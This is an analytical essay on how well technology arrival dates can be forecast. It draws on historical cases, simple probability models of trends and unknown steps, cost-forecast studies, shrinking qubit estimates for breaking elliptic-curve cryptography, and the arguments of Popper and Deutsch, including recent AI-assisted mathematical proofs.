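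Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, replied that hand-picked cases can still be informative if there are few cases to pick from. If history contains only a hundred important advances, and flight and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances surprised almost everyone. This is a sensible way to set a minimum, though 2% is much less than "very often". He also suggested a fairer test, using cases collected by the research group AI Impacts in which a technology suddenly jumped ahead of its trend. Someone could check how many of those jumps surprised experts at the time.

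A third reader worried that Aird's standards were too strict. The reader argued that most expert predictions of the twentieth century have flaws as bad as these, and that a determined critic could always find a reason why a failed prediction was not serious. That is a fair warning about making excuses for failed predictions, but it doesn't make the sample more representative.

Governments hid their work on the atomic bomb, which explains the public's surprise at Hiroshima more simply than poor forecasting does. Harry Truman was not told about the bomb until he became president, and most people on the project did not know what it was for. Aird thinks this secrecy makes it risky to generalise from the bomb to fields that publish their results. He also notes that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear weapons programmes, so more people knew that such a bomb might be coming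 than Yudkowsky's essay suggests.

Flight is a useful comparison because the Wrights did much less to hide their work. Kelly (1955) argued in *They Wouldn't Believe* that American journalists missed the story because they could not believe that men had flown, and later excused themselves by saying the brothers had been secretive. The excuse has some basis, since Wilbur's letter of January 1908 mentions negotiating "on the line of secrecy", and the brothers stopped flying between October 1905 and 1908. Still, for more than four years after the first flight, a well-read person could believe that flying machines were far off. Of these stories, this one best supports Yudkowsky's point about average knowledge, and it does not depend on anyone's memory of a private remark.

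The scored studies are better evidence of how often experts are too pessimistic than these cases are, because the studies include forgotten predictions.

### Right ideas that came too early

In 1988 the writer Stewart Brand published a book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers were designing the computers and networks they expected people to use in the future. The essayist Gwern Branwen read it decades later and found that much of it described ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s, but it mentioned hardly any of the people who later made fortunes from those ideas. In *Timing Technology*, Branwen argues that this is typical. Forecasters often pick the right idea but miss its date by years, and someone else makes the version that succeeds.

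In 1989, the company General Magic envisioned a networked world that people would reach through small touchscreens. Smartphones caught on nearly two decades later, and most of the rewards went to Apple and Google. Even people watching the market closely could not tell when smartphones would take off. Eric Jackson, whom Branwen quotes, expected it to happen in mid-2004 and was disappointed repeatedly until sales suddenly soared.

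An early failure can also convince people that nobody wants a product. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair could see a videophone, but it never replaced the telephone. For years afterwards, people cited it as proof that engineers didn't understand their customers, who supposedly wouldn't want to put on make-up before answering a call. In 2012, Branwen watched an aunt chat by video with her daughter half a continent away on an ordinary iPhone. People had wanted video calls all along, but the early machines weren't good enough.

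Virtual reality took longer still. People foresaw it in the 1950s, more than half a century before anyone had the screens or computing power to do it well. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, spent years trying to make a version that consumers could afford. He thinks companies probably spent more on such attempts, after inflation, than the roughly $2.3 billion Facebook paid in 2014 for Oculus, the maker of the Rift headset. Lanier blames the cost of components, above all sensors, displays and batteries.

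Pioneers can also misjudge what is holding them back. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, thought that Charles Babbage had wasted his time and money in the nineteenth century trying to build a programmable computer from mechanical parts, because the time was not ripe. But in 1970 Michie reported on a poll in which most AI researchers expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, and said there was fair agreement that hardware was not the chief obstacle. He had missed in his own field the problem he recognised in Babbage's, since Branwen estimates that the computers of the time were too weak by a factor of at least a million.

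People keep starting too early partly because they have little reason to wait. Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus, found that researchers had known about the faults of virtual reality headsets for decades, but few wanted to publish a paper concluding that the whole field should stop work for twenty years. Entrepreneurs have a reason to try now in case the right moment has come, because the first company to launch at that moment may take most of the market. Most fail. There were 272 car companies in 1909, and three eventually dominated the industry, though two of those later went bankrupt.

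Branwen still sees value in some of these early attempts, because someone has to keep checking whether an old idea has become practical. Repeated failure is a reason to try an idea less often, but not to abandon it. The people who try too soon bear the losses, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

These examples have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's. Branwen's list consists mostly of ideas that eventually worked, and only their later success shows that the first attempts were early rather than mistaken. The investor Marc Andreessen said in 2014 that the internet ideas of the 1990s had all been correct and "just early". He may be right about many of them, but people can say the same of ideas that have never worked. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list also included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives, and anyone who backed those could still claim to be ahead of their time,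 because the claim has no deadline after which it becomes false.

### The last missing piece

A new product usually needs several things at once. The parts must work, they must be cheap enough, and enough people must want the result. The product can't arrive until the last of these is ready, however early the others were. Take an imaginary headset with four requirements:

| Requirement | Ready in |
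|---|---|
| A sharp enough screen | 1996 |
| Cheap motion sensors | 2005 |
| Enough interested buyers | 2008 |
| A light enough battery | 2012 |

The headset arrives in 2012, when the last of its four requirements, a light enough battery, is met. Having the screen ten years sooner would not have changed that date, but a five-year delay in the battery would have moved it to 2017. In 2008 the headset is four years away, but an enthusiast who sees the other three requirements in place might expect it within a year, and a battery engineer who can't see how to make the battery light enough might say it is decades away.

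People outside the field often make the advance that a technology still needs. According to Branwen, no virtual reality project, however ambitious, could have solved the problem of component costs. Cheaper electronics lowered the price of the old design and also made a new one possible. Early headsets needed magnetic, ultrasonic or optical equipment around the room to track the wearer's head. Once computing was cheap enough, designers could put a camera on the headset and calculate the headset's position from the camera's images.

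Lighter engines similarly helped make powered flight possible. When Chanute introduced Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture, he said engineers had long avoided the subject because no motor was light enough. In 1886 the lightest steam engine weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 steam engines weighed as little as 10, and gas engines 12½ to 15. An engineer who dismissed powered flight in 1886 would have been right about the engines he knew. Even in 1901, two years before the Wrights' first powered flight, Chanute would say only that there was "some hope" of men eventually flying for limited purposes, and that someone still had to solve the problem of stability.

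Sometimes the last missing piece is attention or a way to make money, rather than a component. Luckey thinks someone could have built the Rift in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, and in mid-2008 for about $500, but nobody was paying attention. If he is right, the technology was ready some years before anyone used it, and a forecast based on component prices would have predicted its arrival too early. Google already had a good search engine, but it took four years to find a profitable way to run it, which it did by copying another company's advertising auctions.

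Occasionally, what a technology needs in order to work already exists, but nobody knows it. Guglielmo Marconi's plan to send radio signals across the Atlantic looked doomed, and a sceptic could have reached that conclusion by reasoning correctly from everything physicists knew at the time. The plan worked because an electrically charged layer in the upper atmosphere, which nobody knew about, reflects radio waves back towards the ground.

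There may also be more than one way to build a technology. *Technology Forecasting*, another essay on Branwen's website, argues that pessimists tend to imagine one route, find its hardest step and conclude that the technology will never arrive, even though only one route has to work. The battery engineer in the example was thinking of a portable headset. If customers were happy with one that plugged into the wall, it could have gone on sale in 2008, with the battery problem still unsolved.

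## How do uncertain rates, thresholds and steps spread out the arrival date?

The imaginary headset went on sale in 2012 because batteries became light enough that year. A forecaster in 1996 could not have known the year. She would have had to estimate how fast batteries were improving, how light they had to become, and whether the headset needed something else nobody had thought of. Simple arithmetic shows how much each unknown spreads out the date.

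### A steady trend with good and bad years

Suppose a machine must become a hundred times better before it is useful, and its performance grows by roughly the same percentage each year. Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the machine has a distance *a* = 4.6 to cover. Suppose it covers *m* = 0.35 in an average year, which means that performance grows by 42% and doubles about every two years. The average time to arrival is the distance divided by the rate:

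*a* / *m* = 4.6 / 0.35 ≈ 13 years

Real progress is uneven. Suppose the yearly gain varies around 0.35 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from their average) of *s* = 0.2. In about two years out of three, performance then grows by between 16% and 73%. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so after *t* years the accumulated luck is typically *s* × √*t*, not *s* × *t*. After 13 years that comes to about 0.72. Since the machine covers 0.35 a year, being 0.72 ahead or behind moves the arrival date by about two years. The exact formula gives the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

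*a* × *s*² / *m*³ = 4.6 × 0.04 / 0.043 ≈ 4.3, so the standard deviation is about 2.1 years

A forecaster who knew the rate and the threshold could therefore predict the date quite well, but usually she knows neither. The table shows the average wait for three rates and two thresholds. The number after each ± sign is the standard deviation due to good and bad years.

| Average yearly gain | Hundredfold improvement needed | Thousandfold improvement needed |
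|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (28% a year) | 18.4 ± 3.4 years | 27.6 ± 4.2 years |
| 0.35 (42% a year) | 13.2 ± 2.1 years | 19.7 ± 2.5 years |
| 0.45 (57% a year) | 10.2 ± 1.4 years | 15.4 ± 1.7 years |

At the middle rate, raising the threshold tenfold adds 6.6 years. If the forecaster thinks all six cases are equally likely, her average wait is 17.4 years, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Good and bad years account for only a fifth of that variance, so the standard deviation would still be 5.5 years if progress were smooth.

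As in the engineer's forecast, a drop in the rate of progress moves the date more than an equal rise does. Lowering the rate from 0.35 to 0.25 delays a hundredfold improvement by 5.3 years, while raising it to 0.45 brings the improvement forward by 2.9 years.

Mistakes about the threshold can be much larger than tenfold. If Branwen is right that the computers of 1970 were at least a million times too weak for human-level AI, closing that gap at 0.35 a year would have taken about 40 years.

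### How well past trends predict costs

Forecasters usually estimate a rate from past records, and a short record gives a poor estimate. The typical error is *s* / √*n*, where *n* is the number of yearly changes in the record. With *s* = 0.2 and five changes, the error is about 0.09, so if the measured rate is 0.35, the true rate could easily be 0.26 or 0.44. That spread covers nearly the whole range in the table. With sixteen changes, the likely range narrows to 0.30–0.40, which puts the wait for a hundredfold improvement between 11.5 and 15.4 years.

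Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of forecast on real costs. They gathered records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in a record, they estimated the rate from the five most recent yearly changes, projected it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with the actual cost. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

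They assumed that costs follow a random walk, in which each year starts from where the last one ended, so the effects of a bad year persist. The usual alternative fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treats every departure from it as temporary. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is approximately

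*s*² × (*h* + *h*² / *n*)

where *h* is the horizon in years. (Very short records need a further correction.) The *h* comes from luck that accumulates after the forecast, and the *h*²/*n* from having misjudged the rate. With five past changes, the two contribute equally at a horizon of five years. At twenty years, luck contributes 20 and the misjudged rate contributes 80. With sixteen past changes, the misjudged rate contributes only 25. If *s* is 0.2, a typical twenty-year cost forecast would be wrong by a factor of about seven with the short record and about four with the longer one.

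The errors that Farmer and Lafond measured grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, and shrank as they lengthened the record from four changes to sixteen. However, the squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if random variation were independent from year to year. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their model matched the errors well. At horizons beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although there were fewer forecasts to check at those horizons.

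Their figures also show that a steady trend does not always give a precise date. The cost of transistors fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with noise of 0.24, and that of solar panels at 0.10 with noise of 0.15. Solar panel costs were less erratic from year to year, but the formula for arrival times gives 23 years for a tenfold fall, with a standard deviation of 7, compared with 4.6 years and a standard deviation of 1 for transistors. A slow trend takes many years to make up for one bad year, which is why the rate is cubed in the formula.

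Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper every year since 1980. Even so, Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The test makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving. The thirteen technologies they dropped included crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States had risen two- or threefold. A forecaster at the start of those records would not have known to leave them out. The test also covers only products that already had a price.

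In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts by experts and trend models, made at various past dates for six energy technologies, against costs in 2019. Some of the models projected costs from the passage of time, as Farmer and Lafond had done. Others used Wright's law, which relates cost to how much of a product people have made or installed. The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges were more likely to contain the actual costs.

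But both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the same change probably made several forecasts wrong at once, so the six technologies are not independent tests. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, a research centre involved in the study, warns that governments relying on such forecasts may be overestimating the cost of limiting climate change.

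Expert forecasts can become outdated within a few years, as those for wind power did. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, costs fell far faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected 2050 costs to be half what the 2015 group had forecast.

Experts also tend to be too sure of their figures. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts have often found experts seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside their range too often.

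Comparing two trend models is a weak check on a forecast, because the models tend to make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than those based on time alone, and that the two usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

### When waiting brings no news

Some technologies have no useful trend because they do not work at all until somebody finds a missing idea. A simple model is a 20-sided die that someone rolls once a year until it shows a 1. The chance of success on each roll is 5%, however many rolls have failed. In statistical terms, the hazard (the chance that something happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet) is constant.

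At the start, the average wait is 20 throws. It is still 20 after thirty failures, and still 20 just before the throw that produces the 1, because earlier throws do not affect later ones. Someone who said every year that success was 20 years away on average would be giving the best possible forecast each time, including the year before it happened.

Experts who keep saying that a technology is fifty years away may be right each time. If it has a 2% chance of arriving every year, the average wait remains fifty years for as long as it hasn't arrived. But it also has nearly a 10% chance of arriving within five years, so their listeners would be wrong to conclude that it won't arrive soon.

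The average is also a poor guide to the median and the most likely year. With the 20-sided die, the probability of having thrown a 1 passes 50% on the fourteenth throw. The first 1 is always more likely to come on the next throw than on any particular later one, because it can come later only if every throw before it fails.

In practice, people usually learn something from failures. Suppose a forecaster does not know whether the die has 20 sides or 200 and thinks the two equally likely. Her average wait is 110 throws. After twenty failures, she should be 72% confident that the die has 200 sides, and her average wait rises to 149 more throws. The expected date has moved further away, although she made no mistake and the die has not changed.

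### An unknown number of steps

Many machines need several advances, one after another. Suppose each advance has a constant hazard and takes five years on average, so its duration follows an exponential distribution. The forecaster thinks the machine is equally likely to need any number of advances from one to six. The average number is 3.5, so the average wait is 17.5 years.

There are two sources of uncertainty, and their variances add up:

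- *How long each step takes.* An exponential wait averaging five years has a standard deviation of five years and so a variance of 25. An average of 3.5 steps contributes 87.5.
- *How many steps there are.* The number of steps has a variance of about 2.9. Each step takes five years on average, so this contributes 2.9 × 25, or about 73.

The total is about 160, which gives a standard deviation of 12.7 years. The average wait is almost the same as for the forecaster who was unsure of a steady trend's rate and threshold, but the standard deviation is twice as large.

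Under this model, the machine has a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, a 50% chance within about 15, and a 90% chance within about 35. The engineer's 80% range is nearly the same, from 3 to 34 years. A range this wide is reasonable for someone who thinks the machine needs between one and six more advances, though it may sound evasive. Even if the engineer learned that it needed exactly four, the standard deviation of the arrival date would still be ten years.

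The model also explains how a date can slip while the work goes to plan. Suppose a team completes the first step after exactly five years, and the machine still does not work. The forecaster now knows that between one and five steps remain, or three on average, so she expects to wait another 15 years. Her forecast moves from 17.5 years after the start to 20. If the second step also takes five years and the machine still does not work, her forecast moves to 22.5 years. Her first forecast was not too optimistic, because it included a one-in-six chance that the first step would be enough.

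She can also be close to the end without knowing it. If the third step is the last and the team has just finished the second, the machine is five years away on average, but her best forecast is 12.5 years.

These figures assume that the advances must be made one after another. If four teams can work on four necessary advances at the same time, the machine arrives when the slowest team finishes, which takes 10.4 years on average instead of 20. If any one of the four advances would be enough, the average wait falls to 15 months. A forecaster who knows exactly how hard each problem is can therefore still be badly wrong if she does not know whether the problems must be solved in sequence, can be solved in parallel, or are alternatives.

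### A threshold that moved

Thresholds can change while people are still working towards them. In March 2026, two groups sharply reduced their estimates of how many physical qubits a quantum computer would need to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects the digital signatures on Bitcoin transactions, electronic passports and software updates. Physical qubits are the devices that store quantum information. They make errors, so a machine has to combine several of them, often hundreds, to get one reliable "logical" qubit.

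Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits would be enough. An earlier estimate was about nine million, nearly twenty times as many. The reduction came mainly from a more efficient way of doing the calculation. They withheld the details to keep them from potential attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that they had found the method.

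*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic, describes a different machine for running Google's more efficient calculation. Its qubits are single atoms that lasers hold in place and move around, so that distant qubits can interact. This allows a compact kind of error correction that stores about three logical qubits in every ten physical ones in the machine's memory. The paper's fastest design needs about 26,000 atoms.

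The theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed both results in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*. He wrote that about 25,000 physical qubits might now be enough to attack Bitcoin signatures, while the best estimates a year earlier were in the millions. He guessed that this would take "maybe a year?" off a wait of unknown length.

A year may seem short for such a large reduction. The fortyfold cut that people sometimes cite, from one million to 25,000, compares estimates for two different forms of encryption. The million comes from Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* and refers to RSA-2048, while the 25,000 refers to elliptic curves. For elliptic curves, Cain and colleagues' 26,000 is about 350 times lower than the earlier nine million, and about 19 times lower than the figure Google published the same week.

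If the number of usable qubits grows by a constant percentage each year, even a true fortyfold cut in the threshold would shorten the wait by a fixed number of years, not by a factor of forty. The saving is the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7, divided by the growth rate. At a rate of 0.35 a year, that is 10.5 years, so a machine that had been forty years away would now be about thirty years away.

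Part of the saving may also have been predictable. According to Google, the estimate for RSA-2048 fell from a billion qubits in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and one million in 2025. That is a thousandfold fall in thirteen years, or 0.53 a year in natural logarithms, faster than the machine in the first example was improving. A forecaster who had expected estimates to keep falling would already have included some of the 2026 reduction in her date, and should move it only for the part that surprised her. However, Babbush and colleagues point out that estimates cannot fall indefinitely.

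The estimates also describe very different machines, and more designs appeared after March. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) used superconducting qubits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. IonQ, which builds quantum computers from electrically charged atoms, modelled a machine of its own. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that Oratomic's smallest design would need three years to break one key.

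| Estimate for 256-bit elliptic curves | Kind of qubit | Physical qubits | Time to break one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | superconducting | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest design | neutral atoms | about 10,000 | about 3 years |
| Cain and colleagues, fastest design | neutral atoms | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| IonQ | trapped ions | 20,000 | under 26 days |
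| Pappalardo and colleagues | superconducting "cat" qubits | about 29,600 | about 1 hour |

Some of these designs need fewer qubits because they require each one to perform better. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a qubit goes about a hundred years without the kind of error it suppresses, which is far longer than anyone has measured. They estimate that their machine for breaking RSA-2048 would need 22,593 qubits, or about 45,000 if each went only an hour without that error. Babbush and colleagues argue that half a million qubits of a familiar kind may be easier to build than a much smaller number with more complicated connections.

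Combining the necessary abilities in one machine may delay it more than the number of qubits does. Physicists have already held 6,100 atoms in one array, about a quarter of the number in Cain and colleagues' fastest design, but have not used that array to compute. The most they have used for the full range of error-corrected operations is about 500. Cain and colleagues also assume that the machine can check for errors once every millisecond, whereas a recent experiment on a smaller system took several. They acknowledge that combining all these abilities in one apparatus will take substantial work. If that work takes ten years, needing fewer atoms will not bring the machine much sooner. Maria Violaris, a physicist at another quantum computing company, told Physics World that the smallest design relies mostly on things that laboratories have demonstrated separately, while the fastest rests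 on more speculative assumptions.

For a similar reason, Babbush and colleagues think counting qubits is a poor way to measure progress. They compare quantum computing to the car industry of the late nineteenth century, when steam, electric and petrol cars were still competing. They argue that progress at this stage comes in "discrete jumps", such as getting error rates low enough for error correction to work, or linking separate modules into one machine. This is closer to the model with an unknown number of steps than to a steady trend. A lower threshold could save many years if it made a step unnecessary, for example by letting the whole computer fit into a single module, but otherwise it might save hardly any.

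The estimates kept falling after the spring. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) describes a public contest to improve the main operation in the attack. Contestants tried to lower a score, the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of costly operations. In about two months they cut it by 86%, to less than half of Google's benchmark. Eli Ben-Sasson, head of the blockchain company StarkWare, whose team took part, concluded that every forecast of the date "needs to be cut too".

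He did not say by how much. On the steady trend, halving the number of physical qubits a machine needs would bring the arrival date forward by two years. But the winning design uses 1,151 logical qubits, only slightly fewer than the 1,200 in Google's smaller version, so most of the improvement probably comes from using fewer operations. Using fewer operations would make the attack faster without making the machine much smaller. The contest also left out the physical qubits needed for error correction.

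If progress comes in jumps, small demonstrations may not give much warning either. Some researchers have proposed tracking progress by the longest elliptic-curve key a quantum computer can break, starting at 6 bits and ending at 256. Babbush and colleagues warn that a team might solve all its scaling problems before it can break even a 32-bit key, and then need little time to reach 256 bits.

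## Can future discoveries be predicted at all?

Some of the models in the previous section give each missing advance a yearly chance of success, but two thinkers doubt that anyone can justify such a number. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict the growth of their own knowledge, and the physicist David Deutsch adds that they cannot even give probabilities for events that depend on it. They are right that nobody can fully describe a discovery before making it, but it is much less clear that nobody can estimate when it will happen.

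### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of history and to predict its next stages from them. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he said he had refuted them on strictly logical grounds. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
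2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore theories that aim at such predictions are misconceived.

Few people would dispute the first step, so the argument depends on the second. Popper thought it almost obvious that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, the idea would already have been known in 1957. Popper accepted that this was not a formal proof. He published one in 1982, in *The Open Universe*, arguing that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results.

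Popper held that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions, and that history is unpredictable only to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean knowledge that nobody has yet, which doesn't show that any surprising discoveries lie ahead. Similarly, a teacher can truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, even if the exam contains no such questions. The essay grants that history makes future surprises a safe bet, so the objection weakens Popper's claim to a logical proof more than it weakens his conclusion. It adds that people who cannot know every important future development may still know some of them.

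### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself. MacIntyre concluded that people cannot predict a radically new concept, because they would need to have the concept already to state the prediction.

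The story works because "wheel" names a design. The forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that within ten years two people would be able to move a stone that now takes twenty. He would have said what the invention must do but not how, and anyone could have checked his prediction ten years later. According to Mises Wire, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television in this way, without understanding how to make a set. The mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that within the next century computers would prove theorems well enough to transform pure mathematics. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, this is now starting to happen.

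Mathematics provides the clearest examples. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) calls it the only discipline that can pose a problem and settle it unambiguously a century later. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude in November 2026. According to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Matt Schwartz had bet on 21 December 2024 that someone would prove it by the end of 2026, and he won $200. Schwartz correctly predicted a discovery and a deadline for it without knowing the proof, so Popper's contradiction does not arise.

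However, one winning bet does not show that Schwartz had good grounds for his date, and better-informed people were far off. A week before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days before the announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him saying in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

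Popper's point therefore still applies to the evidence for a forecast. Predicting the date of a discovery does not require knowing the discovery itself, but good evidence for the date would include how much work remains. Yudkowsky argued that people seldom know this until they have nearly finished.

Describing an invention by its function also works only for functions that somebody has thought of. *The Unknowable Future*, Zender's short note on Deutsch's ideas, gives the examples of nuclear power and the internet, which people in 1900 had not conceived of even as unlikely possibilities. Someone in 1900 could still have predicted that a new source of energy would one day compete with coal. That forecast would have come true, but it would not have given anyone a reason to study uranium.

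### Missing knowledge and missing money

Popper's argument hardly applies to projects that need only money and labour. For example, the US agencies replacing their encryption mostly know what to install, and when they finish depends on budgets and staff. But when a quantum computer could break their current encryption depends partly on problems nobody has solved yet.

Deutsch makes a similar distinction in *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the laws of physics permit something, people fail to achieve it either because they do not know how or because they lack the time or wealth.

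Many projects lack both. When President Kennedy promised in 1962 to reach the Moon within the decade, he said the rocket would need alloys that nobody had invented yet. Deutsch thinks it was reasonable to expect success, but that nobody could have given its probability until far into the project, because success depended on unknown solutions to unknown problems. Astronauts landed in July 1969, within the deadline. This shows that a large, well-funded project can meet a deadline even when some of the knowledge is missing at the start. It does not show how often this happens, since people remember the Moon landing partly because it succeeded.

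It can also be hard to tell beforehand which kind of obstacle a problem presents. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see that in his lifetime. But when researchers examined the proof, they found many familiar ideas. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Keating said the proof used things people "had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. The obstacle may partly have been the amount of work required, even though some mathematicians thought a new idea was needed.

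### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch distinguishes a *prediction*, which follows from a good explanation, from a *prophecy*, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. A good explanation is hard to alter without spoiling its account of the facts.

His favourite illustration, given in an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, comes from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*. When Verne wrote it, nobody knew whether there was land or only frozen sea at the South Pole. The book argues that icebergs break off glaciers, which form on land, and that the far south has many more icebergs than the far north, so there must be a southern continent. This is a prediction because it follows from an explanation of where icebergs come from.

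Energy forecasts made in 1900 would have been prophecy, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of power. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power, Deutsch says, might have concluded that the world would soon burn much less fossil fuel and avoid global warming. That forecast would have been wrong because an environmental movement, which nobody in 1900 could have foreseen, turned people against nuclear energy.

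Deutsch applies the rule to himself. Walker pointed out that his book says humans will stop dying of old age within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch answered that if he had written that they would solve the problem "within X years", that was a prophecy and he should not have said it. He was still willing to say that nothing in known biology limits how long humans can live, which is a claim about what is possible, not about when it will happen.

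Deutsch is less strict elsewhere in the interview. He praises Andrei Amalrik's book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which predicted that the country would collapse around then. Deutsch says the book explained why the system could not last and was "only five years out". If an explanation can support a rough date for the fall of a state, it might sometimes support one for an invention. Deutsch could reply that the Soviet system's faults already existed, whereas an invention may depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

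Deutsch's most controversial claim, quoted by Zender, is that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome if new knowledge is going to affect it significantly. Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes a passage in which Deutsch contrasts the future of civilisation with Russian roulette. The player knows the possible outcomes and the chance of each, but nobody knows the possible outcomes for civilisation, "let alone their probabilities".

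For the same reason, Deutsch rejects Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He does accept probabilities for being hit by a rock from the asteroid belt, because astronomers can explain how those rocks move.

The comparison with roulette fits some forecasts better than others. Nobody can list everything that might happen to civilisation, but a forecast with a clear milestone has only two possible outcomes. For example, the engineer's machine will either reach its milestone by the end of 2036 or not. Deutsch's objection to giving a probability can still apply to such a forecast, but it needs a reason other than unknown outcomes.

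### How long conjectures stay open

A forecaster might try to estimate that probability from past discoveries. In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland looked at how long it had taken to solve 18 famous mathematical problems. From these times they estimated a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Readers objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out the unsolved ones, which makes the typical wait look too short.

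Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 settled and 84 still open. A model that gave each conjecture a constant 1% chance of being solved each year fitted the data about as well as more complicated models. Under this model, the average wait for a solution is 100 years. They estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024.

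That figure looks too high even on their own model. At 1% a year, mathematicians have a 41% chance of settling a problem within 53 years, the time from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed P versus NP, to 2024. But by 2012, the first 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. For the remaining twelve years, the same rate gives only an 11% chance, or somewhat more if a growing number of mathematicians speeds up progress. The problem was still open in 2024, which is compatible with either figure.

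Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* also used conjectures from Wikipedia and found a slower rate of resolution. Half of them were still open after 117 years, compared with 69 years in Hisano and Sornette's model. Problems solved within a few years seldom become famous enough to be listed, so both samples make the typical wait look too long.

Hisano and Sornette warned that the data were too sparse, and that mathematics had changed too much over the centuries, to draw a meaningful conclusion. They found that the number of new conjectures had tripled about every 55 years, roughly in step with the world's population.

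Events in 2026 bore out the warning. At a rate of 1% a year, mathematicians should settle about one of the 84 open conjectures each year. The Hindustan Times reported that people using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review published in August, had already found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and it classed only 103 as still open and 93 as partly solved. At least 68 of the 717 dated from before 1990. These counts make the old rate a poor guide, but they do not provide a new one, because the problems come from a much larger pool than Wikipedia's list and researchers tend to write papers about their successes.

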